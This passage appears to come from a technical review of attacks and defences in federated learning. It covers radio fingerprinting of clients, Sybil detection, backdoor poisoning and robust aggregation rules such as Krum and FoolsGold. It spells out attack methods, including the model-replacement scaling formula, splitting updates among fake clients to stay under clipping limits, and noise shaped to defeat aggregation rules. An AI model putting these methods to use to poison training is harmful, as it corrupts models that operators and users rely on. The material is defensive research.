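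Hardware fingerprints could solve the problem of the pause, because a device should keep its fingerprint wherever it goes. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting for Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) surveys experiments on how well this works. An early test on LoRa, a long-range radio system for small sensors, identified devices with 59% to 99% accuracy at up to 100 metres. A test on 13 ultra-wideband devices exceeded 99% accuracy.

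However, fingerprints change over time. A seven-month study of LoRa devices found that the oscillator's frequency error, an obvious feature to use, shifted quickly as a device warmed up after being switched on. The average error stayed fairly stable, so it could still support other evidence. In a Wi-Fi experiment, a recogniser trained on one day did not work at all on another, even though the channel conditions were similar. The fingerprints of some software-defined radios also changed when researchers switched them off and on again. A federated learning client that drops out of training may have restarted, so its fingerprint may have changed too.

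Seven months is short compared with the life of many industrial sensors, and Zhang and colleagues found little research on how ageing affects parts other than the oscillator. An operator would need to update stored fingerprints regularly, and should do so only after a client has proved its identity another way. Otherwise, an impostor could gradually replace the client's fingerprint with its own.

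Replacing the receiver also reduces accuracy. In simulations, accuracy fell by up to 20% when the receiver used for checking had different imperfections from the one used for training, and experiments with real receivers also showed a drop. The same could happen when a vehicle moves from one access point to another. Training on signals from many receivers helps, and one method designed to ignore the receiver's effects worked well across 20 receivers.

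The recogniser also needs a way to reject unknown devices. If it can only choose among enrolled clients, it will match an impostor to whichever client it most resembles.

### Attackers who stand close or imitate the client

An attacker has a similar channel response to the client if their antennas are within a few centimetres of each other. Getting that close to a drone in flight is difficult, but it is easier with an unattended sensor. An attacker farther away could keep trying different positions until the receiver accepts it, so the server should limit failed attempts.

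A better-equipped attacker could shape its signal before sending it so that it arrives looking like the client's. This technique, called precoding, requires good estimates of both the attacker's own channel and the client's. Zhang and colleagues consider attacks on channel-based checks too easy at present and call for research into how to make such attacks harder. They mention one encouraging result for angle of arrival, a proof that an attack can succeed only under very strict conditions on the attacker's position and equipment.

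Attackers can imitate hardware fingerprints too. A software-defined radio lets its user adjust many of the imperfections that a recogniser uses to identify devices, and researchers have changed them on ordinary smartphones with modified firmware. Other researchers made a recogniser identify a device as a client of their choice by adding small disturbances to its input. It is less clear whether such disturbances still work after travelling through a real radio channel.

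In their 2026 Wi-Fi experiments, Guo and colleagues assumed that the attacker does not try to copy the client's channel. Their test would probably do worse against an attacker skilled enough to copy the channel.

One possible defence is for the receiver to change the channel at random and check that the client's signal changes as predicted. It could change the channel with a panel that reflects radio waves in adjustable directions or, if the receiver is on a drone, by moving. Checking both the channel and the hardware fingerprint also helps, since the attacker would have to imitate both.

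### Finding several identities on one transmitter

To find Sybil identities, the receiver instead looks for clients whose signals are too similar to come from separate devices. Xiao, Greenstein and colleagues (2009) applied channel measurements to this problem in *Channel-based detection of sybil attacks in wireless networks*, and *The Mason Test* adapted the idea for networks of ordinary devices that do not trust each other.

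A federated learning operator who can match logins to hardware addresses should do so before comparing radio channels. Fake clients that share one Wi-Fi connection also share a hardware address, so this check will find them without measuring any signals. Comparing channels becomes useful when the attacker changes its hardware address for each identity.

False alarms add up faster in this search because the receiver compares pairs of clients. 100 honest clients form 4,950 pairs, and if 1% of those pairs look alike by chance, the receiver reports about 50 false matches. Requiring a match at several different times removes many of these, but not those between honest sensors that are mounted side by side or send their updates through the same gateway.

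An attacker can also move its transmitter each time it switches identity, so that each identity seems to come from a different place. *The Mason Test* includes a challenge-response step to detect this, in which having to answer for several identities in quick succession leaves the attacker little time to move. Buying a separate radio for each identity also defeats the comparison, but it makes each fake client more expensive.

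### When a radio check is worth adding

A radio check is most useful when the operator runs the receivers, the clients stay in one place and someone may have copied their keys. A factory with seven fixed machines fits this description. With 24 rounds a day and a 1% false-alarm rate, its staff would handle fewer than two false alarms a day.

The operator needs receivers that report channel measurements and a reliable way to link each measurement to a login. TLS does not interfere with the measurements, because a Wi-Fi receiver measures the channel from a known pattern at the start of each packet, not from the encrypted contents. In over-the-air aggregation, the receiver has to check each client before the clients' signals overlap.

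The check does not replace cryptographic identity, because the receiver needs a genuine first measurement of each client, and a cryptographic login is the obvious way to get one. If a fake client enrols, the receiver will store that client's signal as genuine. A compromised client also passes the check, because it transmits from the right place with the right hardware. For most operators, moving keys into secure hardware is a better first step, because it works wherever the client is.

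Radio checks are of little use when clients reach the server over the internet. A phone's signal ends at a home router or a mobile base station, which passes on the data but normally not the channel measurement. The server receives the same kind of packets from a genuine phone as from an impostor in another country. A mobile operator could measure the signal and report the result, but only if it agreed to cooperate with the server's operator. A home router's report is unreliable if the attacker owns the router.

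A factory server that also accepts logins from the internet has the same weakness, because an impostor with a copied key can log in remotely without transmitting near the receivers. The operator should either refuse internet logins or require every upload to match a transmission that the factory's receivers measured.

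## How fake clients and overheard updates strengthen backdoors

An attacker that gets past the identity checks, with a stolen key or fake clients, can plant a backdoor during training. A single client can be enough, but extra identities help the attacker keep each update small and renew the backdoor before it fades. Overheard updates probably help less, because every client already receives the global model.

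### Four ways to plant a backdoor

The simplest attack flips labels in a client's own training data, but regular testing could reveal that a whole class has been flipped. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) instead relabelled only unusual images, such as green cars, as birds. This backdoor doesn't need a pattern added to the image, because any photograph of a green car can trigger it.

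Another method adds a trigger to some of one client's images and gives those images the target label. The attack in *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an AI image editor to put realistic black sunglasses on people in the attacker's training photographs.

The attacker can also divide a trigger among several clients. Each trains on one piece, and the attacker later shows the model the whole trigger. In model replacement, the attacker trains a backdoored model and enlarges its update so that the server's average becomes that model.

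| Method | What more identities add | What a stolen identity adds | What overheard updates might add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | More poisoned updates | A place without enrolling | Very little |
| Trigger in one client's data | More chances to renew the backdoor | The global model, to fit the trigger to | A better disguise |
| Divided trigger | A client for each piece | One of those clients | A better disguise |
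| Model replacement | Less enlargement per client | More weight, if the client has a large share | The honest changes to cancel out |

An attacker can gain more by stealing a client's identity than by creating many fake clients. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, an identity check rejected all 15 fake clients that had flipped their labels, and the model scored within 0.01 of its result without an attack. But when the two largest genuine clients flipped their labels, the score fell to 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204 in three runs (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). The test measured general damage rather than a backdoor, but an impostor using a large client's identity would have the same weight in the average as that client.

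### Replacing the global model

In an equal average of ten updates, the server calculates

w_new = w + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀) / 10

where w is the current model and each u is the change one client sends. If the attacker is client 10 and wants the new model to be x, it has to send

u₁₀ = 10 · (x − w) − (u₁ + … + u₉)

The attacker normally doesn't know the nine honest changes. As training converges, however, they increasingly reflect quirks of each client's data and mostly cancel out. The attacker can then ignore their sum and send

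u₁₀ ≈ 10 · (x − w)

Suppose a weight stands at 1.00 and the attacker wants it to be 1.20. The server divides the sum of the clients' changes by 10, so the attacker sends a change of 2.00 instead of 0.20. If the honest changes add up to 0.05, the new weight is 1.205, which is close enough. Early in training, the honest changes might add up to 0.90, and the new weight would be 1.29.

An attacker could correct this error by overhearing all nine honest updates before sending its own and subtracting their exact sum, which would give 1.20 at any stage. It would have to upload last and miss nothing, and TLS would stop it from reading the updates at all. In tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, one enlarged update made without this information immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100% and did not affect ordinary accuracy.

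To replace the global model completely, an attacker may need to enlarge its update by a factor greater than the number of clients in the round. In one experiment, the server moved the model only a tenth of the way towards the average of ten clients' models, so full replacement required an update 100 times its normal size, though smaller enlargements also worked well. An attacker who doesn't know the right factor can raise it each round and test the next global model for the backdoor.

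### Dividing the enlargement among identities

If the attacker controls four of the ten selected clients, each of the four needs to enlarge its update only 2.5 times. In the example, each sends a change of 0.50, and together they still contribute 2.00. Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the update this way among their attackers whenever the server picked several of them.

Splitting a malicious change among fake clients makes it harder to catch by size. If the server averages changes from ten clients and shrinks any change above 0.60 to that limit, a lone attacker's change of 2.00 becomes 0.60 and moves the average by only 0.06. Four fake clients sending changes of 0.50 each stay under the limit and together move the average by 0.20, as much as the single change would have without the limit.

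*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attack that lets a lone attacker stay within the limit. It keeps the backdoored model so close to the global one that even the enlarged update is within the limit. With a limit of 0.60 and tenfold enlargement, the two models can differ by only 0.06. An attacker controlling four clients could use a model that differs by 0.24, which leaves more room for a backdoor.

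However, the four clients must take part in the same round. If the server draws ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker with four identities has all of them selected about once in 18,700 rounds. To average four places per round, the attacker needs 40 of the 100 identities. That would mean compromising many real devices, but creating that many fake clients may be easy.

*DarkFed* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a backdoor's success can depend on the share of clients that attackers control. Against a defence that limits update size, model replacement succeeded on 97.93% of triggered inputs when attackers made up 20% of clients, but on only 0.53% when they made up 1%. The success rate of 3DFed, a newer attack, fell from 98.71% to 0.52%.

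Fake clients lack real training data but may not need it. The attack in *DarkFed* trains on unrelated images, teaching the new model to match the global model's outputs on clean images and to give the target label on images with the trigger. Li and colleagues used pictures of road signs to attack a model that classifies small photographs. The backdoor worked 99.81% of the time, and ordinary accuracy was 88.93%, compared with 89.17% when the attack used real photographs from the original task. With images of random noise, the backdoor worked up to 98.36% of the time. These figures come from altering a single model, before any averaging with honest clients.

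If the server weights clients by dataset size, the factor by which an impostor must enlarge its update depends on the impersonated client's share of the data. In the earlier example, an impostor posing as client A, with a 10% share, would need to enlarge its update tenfold, but one posing as client B, with 30%, would need a factor of only 3.3. The impostor doesn't need B's data to gain this advantage, as long as the server keeps using B's recorded dataset size.

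### Why backdoors fade and how identities renew them

Honest clients don't train on the attacker's trigger, so their updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. This happens fastest early in training, when honest clients are learning the same common patterns and their combined update is large. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly, whereas those planted near convergence tended to last.

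The choice of trigger also affects how long a backdoor lasts. A backdoor triggered by cars in front of striped walls lasted longer than one triggered by green cars, perhaps because honest clients had images more like the green cars. In a model that predicts the next word, backdoors tied to common phrases faded sooner.

The server's settings also affect how long a backdoor lasts. Dao and colleagues found that when the server moves its model further towards each new average, a backdoor takes hold faster but also fades faster after the attack. They recommend moving 40% to 60% of the way as a compromise.

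More identities let the attacker renew the backdoor more often. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random each round, an attacker with ten identities takes part in about two rounds out of three, compared with one in ten for an attacker with a single identity.

A few clients may be enough for model replacement. In a word-prediction test with about 83,000 clients, Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed to control only 0.01% of them, or about eight, to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50% over 100 rounds. Ordinary data poisoning needed far more, but the paper is inconsistent about how many. It gives both 400 clients and 2.5%, which would be about 2,000. The server in these tests did not limit the size of updates.

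Another advantage of fake clients is that they can all train on the same data. Dao and colleagues tested two methods for making backdoors last and found that both depended on whether the malicious clients shared a dataset. With different datasets, the malicious clients' updates pointed in different directions, and training by honest clients erased the backdoor more easily. But sharing data may make the updates more alike, which a server that tests for similarity could notice.

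An attacker that can send only a few updates can instead plan for what honest clients will do next. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), the attacker simulates several future rounds, using its own data in place of other clients' data, and adjusts its update so that the backdoor will survive those rounds. In one test, the attacker sent 100 of about 20,000 updates, all in the first 500 rounds. At the end of training, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time, compared with 20% for an attack without the simulation.

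### The first results on divided triggers

In *DBA*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced the divided trigger and reported that it was stronger and lasted longer than a whole one. In their test on handwritten digits, four attackers each planted one piece of the trigger, in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. For comparison, a single attacker planted the whole trigger in round 18. After 50 more rounds, the divided trigger worked 89% of the time and the whole one 21%.

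However, Xie and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels about equal, but not the number of attackers. The divided attack sent four enlarged updates and the undivided attack sent one, so the difference could come from the extra updates.

Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who poison the model repeatedly, but they placed every attacker in every round, which a real attacker could not arrange if the server chose clients at random. When Dao and colleagues used random selection on handwritten characters, the divided trigger worked 0.2% of the time, compared with 65.2% for a whole trigger with the same number of pixels. The divided attack improved when they put its clients back in the same rounds. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) reports that the divided attack failed similarly under random selection on a dataset with 200 classes of images,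 even though the server had no defence.

### Dividing the trigger or adding attackers

In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (November 2026) reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients together. None compared a divided trigger with a whole trigger planted by the same number of attackers. Lian and colleagues made that comparison in 875 simulated training runs, 20 of which did not finish.

In most runs, the server picked ten of 100 clients at random. Increasing the number of attackers from one to four, all with the whole trigger, raised the backdoor's success rate in every configuration. In the main experiment, the average gains ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points. With 14 attackers, the gain reached 83.4 points. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate much less, by between −16.5 and +18.5 points, when the whole-trigger and split-trigger attacks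 were tuned equally.

They also reused the design of the 2020 experiment on small photographs. The table compares each attack's results 100 rounds after the last poisoned update with those of a single attacker who sends one update.

| Attackers | Updates sent by each | Trigger used by each | Backdoor success compared with one update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | One | One piece | 8.5 points higher |
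| Four | One | Whole | 22.8 points higher |
| One | Four | Whole | Within 6.1 points of four attackers with the whole trigger |

The divided trigger beat the single update, as in 2020, but the same four attackers did better still with the whole trigger. One attacker who sent four updates did nearly as well. The number of poisoned updates therefore seems to matter more than the number of clients that send them, and extra identities help because they give an attacker more turns to send updates.

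Dividing the trigger can still help, depending on where the pieces are. On small photographs, after 100 honest rounds, the divided trigger was 9.6 points behind the whole one when the pieces were close together, but 16.6 points ahead when they were in the four corners of the image. Xie and colleagues found in 2020 that corner pieces did badly. They used single enlarged updates, whereas the newer corner tests used repeated updates of normal size. That may explain the disagreement, but neither study tested it.

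Lian and colleagues also found that the pieces can work as triggers on their own. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece typically worked 86% as often as the whole trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. Defenders searching for a backdoor should therefore look for partial triggers too. In the study's repair tests, removing the whole trigger also disabled the pieces. However, one repair method left a corner trigger working 58.4% of the time if it had been divided into pieces and 35.4% if it had not.

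The finding about extra attackers is the most reliable because it held in every run. Lian and colleagues added the layout tests after seeing their main results, and ran five repetitions per setting. All their triggers were small patches in images, so the results may not apply to other triggers, such as sunglasses or phrases.

### Do overheard models improve triggers?

Wan and colleagues suggested that overheard models could improve a trigger, but they did not test this. The gain would probably not be large, because the trigger has to fool the global model, and every malicious participant already receives that model in full during training, as *Turning Federated Learning Systems Into Covert Channels* (2021) points out.

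Attacks that use only the global model already work well. The triggers described earlier, which caused up to 60% of test images to be misclassified before any poisoning, were fitted to the global model alone. In *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has one client and no access to honest clients' data or models. It searches for a faint pattern that already pushes the global model towards the target class, then trains its client so that the model's internal representation of images with the pattern resembles that of genuine images from the class. Zhu and colleagues report that the backdoor still worked after 1,000 rounds without the attacker, while conventional ones usually faded within 100 to 200.

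Overheard updates are more likely to help in other ways. The attacker can use them to disguise its own updates, as in the untargeted attacks described earlier, and could also use them to simulate future rounds more realistically. Wen and colleagues describe an ideal attacker who knows what other clients will send, but an eavesdropper hears only what they have already sent.

Overheard updates may help an attacker aim a backdoor at one particular client. *Sniper Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that uses individual clients' models to generate imitation data for each client. The global model alone would not provide these separate models, so an attacker outside the server might have to overhear them.

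To measure how much overheard updates help, researchers could run the same attack with and without them, keeping the defence and the number of malicious clients the same. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of extra clients for the effect of eavesdropping, much as earlier studies did with divided triggers.

### Evidence from radio links and from simulations

The experiments on real radio equipment cover how an attacker gets in, while the backdoor results come from simulations without a radio link.

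| Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An attacker intercepts unencrypted traffic | Tests on real Wi-Fi equipment |
| An impostor with a copied key gets its updates into the average | One test over real Wi-Fi, without poisoning |
| More malicious clients strengthen a backdoor | Repeated simulations without a radio link |
| Overheard models improve a trigger | An untested suggestion |

Over a real wireless link, these attacks could work better or worse than the results above. If an attacker jammed four of the nine honest clients in a ten-client round, and the server averaged the six updates that arrived, the attacker would need to enlarge its update only sixfold, instead of tenfold, to replace the model. But the attacker's own uploads can fail too. This is a particular risk when the trigger is divided among clients, since a client with a poor connection may leave its piece out of the training.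 Giving each client two overlapping pieces would reduce that risk. In simulations by Lian and colleagues, overlap also left the backdoor 10 to 14 points stronger on small photographs, 100 rounds after the attack ended.

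## Screening updates at the server

Even if a malicious client passes the identity checks, the server can examine its update before averaging it. It can then shrink the update, give it less weight or leave it out. Researchers call this screening robust aggregation, and they call a client Byzantine if it may send any update.

The server has no access to the training data, so it has to screen each update by its values. Every screening rule therefore relies on an assumption about how malicious updates differ from honest ones, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

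### Two Sybils among five clients

Suppose a model has three weights. Honest clients D, E and F hold different data, so each raises a different weight. Two Sybils both lower the first weight, and their updates differ only slightly.

| Client | Change to weight 1 | Change to weight 2 | Change to weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | +1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Sybil 1 | −1.0 | +0.1 | 0 |
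| Sybil 2 | −1.0 | 0 | +0.1 |

The three honest clients alone would raise every weight by 0.33. A plain average of all five lowers the first weight by 0.20 and raises the others by 0.22. The Sybils have reversed D's contribution to the model and done little harm elsewhere.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) reports the same effect with handwritten digits. Each of ten honest clients held images of a different digit, and the Sybils held 1s labelled as 7s. The model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil and 96.2% with two. Only one honest client had any 1s, so two Sybils outweighed it. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only from 90.2% to 88.8%.

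### Limits on update size

The simplest rule sets a maximum size M and scales down any larger update u:

u · min(1, M / ‖u‖)

where ‖u‖ is the update's length, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The rule assumes that attackers need large updates, as they do in model replacement. In the example, all five updates have a length of about 1, so a limit that spares the honest clients does nothing to the Sybils.

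In the hospital simulation in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, limiting the size of updates did not reduce the damage from a Sybil attack. Five Sybils trained on real patient records with the outcomes reversed, and their updates were of ordinary size. With ten honest hospitals, the model scored 0.737 with the limit and 0.741 without it, compared with about 0.87 when nobody attacked (guessing would score 0.5).

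In the survey *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Deshmukh (2024) adds that limits on update size work less well when the attacker controls many clients or aims a backdoor at a kind of data that few honest clients have.

### Trimmed mean and median

The trimmed mean drops the extreme values for each weight, while the median keeps only the middle value. Both assume that honest clients are the majority and that their values lie close together.

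In the example, discarding one value at each end leaves −1.0, 0 and 0 for the first weight, so the trimmed mean lowers it by 0.33, more than the plain average did. The median is zero for all three weights, which blocks the Sybils but also means the model learns nothing from D, E or F, because no two of them raised the same weight.

When honest clients are more alike, the median and the trimmed mean both work well against a minority of Sybils. In the hospital simulation with five Sybils that had reversed outcomes, the model scored 0.883 with the median and 0.879 with the trimmed mean. With ten Sybils, half of all participants, the scores fell to 0.186 and 0.191, which means the model ranked patients in nearly reverse order.

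Enrolment checks can keep attackers in the minority, and the median can then limit the influence of those that remain. In the test described earlier, where the two largest hospitals reversed their own outcomes, replacing the plain average with the median raised the score from as low as 0.204 to 0.893. With both the credential check and the median in place, the score was also 0.893 when 15 Sybils tried to join.

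These rules can discard few values when a federation is small. With four clients, the trimmed mean can discard only one value at each end, which makes it identical to the median. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that two coordinated attackers among four clients did as much damage under this rule as with no defence at the server.

### Krum

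Krum looks at whole updates instead of separate weights. It assumes that honest updates form a tight group, and it gives each update a score:

score(i) = Σ ‖u_i − u_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates nearest to u_i

Here n is the number of clients in the round and f is the number of attackers the operator wants to tolerate. The server adopts only the update with the lowest score. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients, so a factory with seven machines can tolerate two attackers. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates.

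Five clients allow f = 1, so each score in the example covers the two nearest neighbours.

| Client | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| D | 2.00 + 2.00 | 4.00 |
| E | 1.81 + 2.00 | 3.81 |
| F | 1.81 + 2.00 | 3.81 |
| Sybil 1 | 0.02 + 1.81 | 1.83 |
| Sybil 2 | 0.02 + 1.81 | 1.83 |

Krum adopts one of the Sybils' updates in full and lowers the first weight by 1.0, five times as much as the plain average.

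This example has one more attacker than Krum allows, but Krum would fail even within its limit. Adding two honest clients, each raising a weight that no other client raises, would bring the total to the required seven. A Sybil would still have the lowest score, at 3.84, compared with 5.81 for the lowest-scoring honest client. Krum fails here because the honest updates are far apart. Fung and colleagues saw the same problem with Multi-Krum, which removed honest clients when their updates varied more than the Sybils' did.

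One remedy is to make honest updates more alike before applying the rule. *ByzFL* (2025), a software framework for testing defences, includes nearest-neighbour mixing, which blends each update with those closest to it, and bucketing, which combines updates in small groups. These steps help when clients' data overlap somewhat, but they can mix malicious updates into honest ones.

As with the trimmed mean, a random draw of clients can include more attackers than Krum can handle. If 30 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten each round, about 35% of rounds will include more than three attackers, which is Krum's limit for ten clients.

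Attackers can also get past Krum while staying within its limit. Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, simulated 100 clients, with ten in each round, three of them malicious. Their attack uses the attackers' own data to estimate what honest updates look like, then shapes the backdoored updates to resemble them. The table shows results on small photographs.

| Rule | Backdoor success, enlarged updates | Backdoor success, shaped updates | Ordinary accuracy, shaped updates |
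|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.5% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Krum | 7.9% | 100% | 91.8% |
| Multi-Krum | 5.4% | 99.7% | 93.1% |

Krum stopped the crude attack, but the shaped attack was slightly more successful under Krum than under plain averaging. This is probably because Krum adopts a single update, so honest updates do not dilute a malicious one that is selected. Encrypting the uploads would not have stopped the attackers, because they did not need to overhear anyone. However, they needed data similar to the honest clients', and the simulation guaranteed them three places in each round.

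In the aircraft-engine study, by contrast, Krum withstood the two attackers who defeated the median. With four clients and f set to one, Krum compares each update with a single neighbour, so two identical malicious updates would have scored zero and been selected. The attackers' updates presumably differed. Krum's results against untargeted attacks varied widely between runs.

### Trusted references and clusters

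A server that holds some clean data can train the model on it and use the resulting update as a reference. FLTrust, the best-known method of this kind, scores each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update. The method does not require most clients to be honest, but it requires the server's data to be representative of all clients' data. Hospitals often join a federation because no central body is allowed to hold such data.

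Fung and colleagues tested a related check, which rejects updates that lower accuracy on a trusted test set. The server had 10,000 test images covering all ten digits, and the clients were ten honest ones and five Sybils. The check rejected all the Sybils, but it also rejected nine of the ten honest clients, because each held images of only one digit and its updates made the model worse at recognizing the others.

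Clustering methods sort updates into groups and usually keep the largest. They fail when the attackers' updates form the largest group, and a method that always makes two groups will discard honest updates even when nobody is attacking.

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas. It relies on a few clients, at least two, that are known to be honest. The server reduces each update to two numbers that capture the largest differences between clients, groups the updates that lie close together, and keeps the group around the known honest clients. A small neural network helps recover honest updates at the group's edge.

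They compared it with other rules in a federation of 20 clients that trained on small photographs. The attack in the table shifts the average honest update by an amount small enough to stay within the normal spread.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | 10% malicious | 60% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.0% | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 62.1% | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 81.2% | 36.2% | 16.7% |
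| Krum | 73.5% | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 80.6% | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian (clustering) | 81.4% | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| EnCAgg | 81.6% | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Two malicious clients out of 20 were enough to defeat the median and the trimmed mean. Even without an attack, the median lowered accuracy by about 20 points and Krum by nearly nine. FLTrust did much better against another attack, keeping 79.4% accuracy with 60% of clients malicious, so it is vulnerable to subtle attacks rather than to large numbers of attackers.

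Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the rule, sees the honest updates, and hides the damage in the differences that EnCAgg discards when it reduces each update to two numbers. With 60% of clients malicious, EnCAgg still reached 94.7%, while the other rules fell to between 70% and 76%. Oddly, the attack hurt every other rule more than EnCAgg, the rule it was tailored to, and a better-designed attack might do more damage.

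EnCAgg's main drawback is that it needs some clients that are known to be honest. A factory could use machines it guards closely, but the operator of a phone app would have to run its own phones. An attacker who stole the key of one of these clients could distort the whole screening process. The study did not test this case.

### FoolsGold

Krum treats similar updates as trustworthy, while Fung and colleagues' defence, FoolsGold, treats close similarity as a sign that one attacker controls several clients. *ProDiGy* (2025) describes this difference as a general split between defences against Byzantine clients and defences against Sybils.

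FoolsGold assumes that honest clients have different data and that Sybils share a goal. It sets each client's weight in four steps:

1. The server adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far. Random variation between rounds partly cancels, and a shared goal becomes easier to see.
2. It finds each client's highest cosine similarity to any other client.
3. It reduces the similarity if the other client has an even closer match elsewhere. This step, called pardoning, protects an honest client that happens to resemble a Sybil.
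4. It subtracts the highest remaining similarity from 1 to get a value a, and rescales these values so that the largest is 1. The client's weight is then ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1.

The last step pushes most weights to either zero or the maximum. If the rescaling changes nothing, a similarity above about 0.62 gives a weight of 0, and one below about 0.38 gives full weight.

In the example, the Sybils' similarity to each other is 0.99. Their value of a is 0.01, for which the formula gives −4.1, and the cut-off sets their weight to 0. E has a similarity of 0.10 to Sybil 1, which pardoning reduces to 0.01, so E keeps full weight. F keeps full weight for the same reason, and D does because it resembles no other client. The server averages only the updates from D, E and F and raises every model weight by 0.33, the same result as without the Sybils.

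FoolsGold does not require the operator to guess the number of attackers, and more Sybils make the pattern clearer. In the digit test, it withstood an attack by 990 Sybils alongside ten honest clients. Without its last step, the attack succeeded because 990 small weights still added up to a large one. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the clients, even though Fung and colleagues gave it the exact number of attackers. FoolsGold still worked with nine Sybils and ten honest clients. When five Sybils tried to make the model confuse two digits, the highest success rate for any pair was 2%.

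Most of these experiments did not use the summed history. In a separate test, where Sybils mixed in correct data and trained on one example at a time, FoolsGold needed the history to stop them. The history helps little in a very large federation where most phones take part once. Comparing every pair of clients also becomes slow as the number of clients grows.

### Where FoolsGold fails

FoolsGold detects Sybils by the similarity of their updates, so it cannot detect a lone attacker this way. It may also penalise an honest client whose data is similar to the attacker's. When a single client tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model read marked digits as 7, the backdoor failed, but overall accuracy fell below 80% because the model no longer recognised genuine 7s well. Fung and colleagues combined FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, set to expect one attacker, and the combination stopped a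 lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time.

Sybils can also vary their updates. For example, one can add random noise and another subtract the same noise, so that the two updates look different but their sum is unchanged. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the weights that most affect the model's output. Comparing fewer than 10% of the weights stopped the attack, but comparing only 1% made honest clients look alike and lowered accuracy. Sybils can also limit how often they send poisoned updates to keep their similarity low. At the strictest setting tested, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for each honest client with opposing data, which is difficult only if identities are hard to obtain.

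The hospital simulation measured how noise affects several rules. Ten Sybils joined ten honest hospitals, and each Sybil sent the same random update with its own noise added. At a noise level of 1, the noise is as strong as the shared update.

| Noise level | Median | Krum | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | Below 0.5 | 0.888 |
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.896 | 0.893 |
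| 1 | 0.792 | 0.897 | Failed |

No noise level defeated all three rules, so an attacker benefits from knowing which one the server uses. FoolsGold failed at the highest noise level because the honest hospitals, which were learning the same medical patterns, now resembled each other more than the Sybils did. Even with five Sybils, FoolsGold gave all the weight to the Sybils by round 26, 16 rounds after the attack began, and the score fell to 0.464. The simulation left out the comparison of influential model weights that Fung and colleagues designed against noise, so the full method might have done better.

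FoolsGold can also reduce the weight of honest clients that send similar updates. Seven machines of one type on a factory floor, for example, may produce updates as alike as those from a group of Sybils. Before turning on FoolsGold, an operator should calculate the similarities in a run with known honest clients and check that none of them loses its weight.

### Sybils hidden by privacy noise

When clients add noise to their updates for differential privacy, the server expects noisy updates, so an attacker can hide malicious changes in the noise. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, simulated 100 clients, 20 of which the attacker controlled. They call these 20 Sybils, although all were real clients that had been compromised rather than fake ones.

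Honest clients used an ε of 8 and the attacker's clients an ε of 0.3. The noise grows as ε shrinks, so the attacker's clients could add about 27 times as much noise. They also adapted the noise to the server's rule. Against Krum, they all sent the same noisy update, so the distance between their updates was zero. Against the trimmed mean, they chose noise that opposed the direction in which each weight was moving. The table gives the model's error rate on handwritten digits.

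| Rule | No attack | Unshaped random noise | Noise shaped for the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3% | 24% | 90% |
| Krum | 3% | 3% | 14% |
| Trimmed mean | 3% | 5% | 85% |

Noise that an attacker chooses to oppose the training no longer gives differential privacy, but the server receives only the noisy update and cannot easily detect the difference. If honest clients used an ε below 8, they would add more noise, which would probably make an attack harder to detect.

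Jiang and colleagues' defence starts when the model's error falls more slowly than expected. The server splits the clients into two halves, averages each half, and asks a random set of clients to report their error on both averages. It keeps dividing the worse half until about ten clients are left, then excludes them from the round. This restored the 3% error rate.

That result is hard to explain, because excluding about ten clients leaves at least ten of the attacker's 20 in the average. The defence also relies on truthful error reports, and the attacker's clients could send false ones.

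### Federations without a server

Some federations have no server. Instead, each device averages its model with those of its neighbours, which could suit radio devices that can reach only others nearby. An attacker can attach one Sybil to each neighbourhood. FoolsGold would miss this attack because no device has two Sybils to compare.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, adapted FoolsGold to this setting and called the result SybilWall. Each device keeps a running sum of its models, signs it and sends it to its neighbours. It also passes on one signed sum received from another device, usually one close by. A device can therefore compare a neighbour with distant devices, although it averages only its neighbours' models.

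With 99 honest devices and up to eight connections each, SybilWall was the only one of six rules consistently among the best. Most of the others failed when the attacker had about four connections to every honest device. Adding more Sybils made the attack less successful.

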